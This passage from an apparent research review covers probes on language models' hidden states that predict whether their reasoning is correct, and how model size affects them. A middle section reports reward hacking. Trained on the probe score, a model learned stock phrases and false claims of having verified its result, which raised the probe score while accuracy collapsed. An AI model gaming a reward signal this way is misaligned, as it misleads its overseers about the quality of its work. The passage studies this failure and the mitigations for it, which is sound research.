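The gain within each problem is smaller than the pooled gain, but it supports the idea that reinforcement learning can sharpen the separation between correct and incorrect reasoning on the same problem. The AUROC fell at confident phrases, so the improvement wasn't general.

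Most of the separation already existed after imitation training, contrary to the stronger claim that imitation leaves it largely absent. The direction also changed little during reinforcement learning, since a probe fitted beforehand still had an AUROC of 0.953 afterwards. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Countdown may be unusually favourable to probes. The model tries combinations and can write out each result and compare it with the target, so the hidden state at the end of the reasoning may record little more than whether the search succeeded. A long proof or a chemistry question has no such simple check. The result also comes from student work on one task, so the near-perfect AUROC may not be typical of outcome-trained models.

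### A readable signal that failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy next replaced the checker's verdict with the probe's score as the reward, and performance fell sharply. When training started from the model that had already had reinforcement learning, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 in 100 steps, while the checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two scores moved roughly together for the first 30 steps, then diverged. On the evaluation problems, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. When training started from the imitation-trained model, it fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

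The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stock features, including "let me", "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. In the ordinary outcome-trained model, 15% of rollouts had at least three of them, and the number of features correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the run that started from imitation, every rollout ended up with at least three, and the correlation dropped to 0.03.

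The probe was therefore not a safe reward, despite its AUROC of 0.98. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the outputs a model normally produces, but training pushes the model toward high-scoring outputs, including kinds that were rare or absent when the probe was fitted. The same weakness could affect any latent reward used for training. Methods that only choose among finished answers are less vulnerable, although they can still pick an answer whose score is too high.

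The collapse resembles the one He and colleagues found with majority-vote rewards. Their result supports the general finding but doesn't replicate this experiment, because their rewards don't come from probes on hidden states. Latent-GRPO's short published runs showed no collapse, which suggests that a reward from hidden states doesn't always fail quickly.

The collapse didn't occur when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1, however high the probe's score. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, but the difference wasn't significant when they counted one rollout per problem. Combining the scores is safer, but it still requires a checker, and the main attraction of a latent reward is not needing one. They tested these rewards only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so it's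 unclear whether a larger model would exploit the probe earlier or later in training.

### The range of sizes tested

Most of the evidence on models' own reasoning comes from models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Latent-GRPO's main experiments stop at 4 billion, and CLUE's at 8 billion. The code study by Campos and colleagues uses somewhat larger models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Coder-30B, but both use only a few billion parameters per token. In the original programming language, its probes separated good from bad programs for the same problem better in the smaller model.

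In the main result at 70 billion parameters, Marks and Tegmark found that the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements a model read shared a truth direction only in the larger model. If directions for correctness also became more general with size, a single probe or pair of centroids would work on more tasks. But a larger model's own errors may be harder to find, since it has already avoided the mistakes it can detect. Results from small models can't show which effect is stronger, and Sun and colleagues caution that larger models may behave in qualitatively different ways.

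A convincing test of the effect of model size would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way. For each model, it would select questions that the model answers correctly about half the time and report the AUROC within each question. It would then repeat the comparison on questions that every model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, to check that the result wasn't caused by using different questions for each model.
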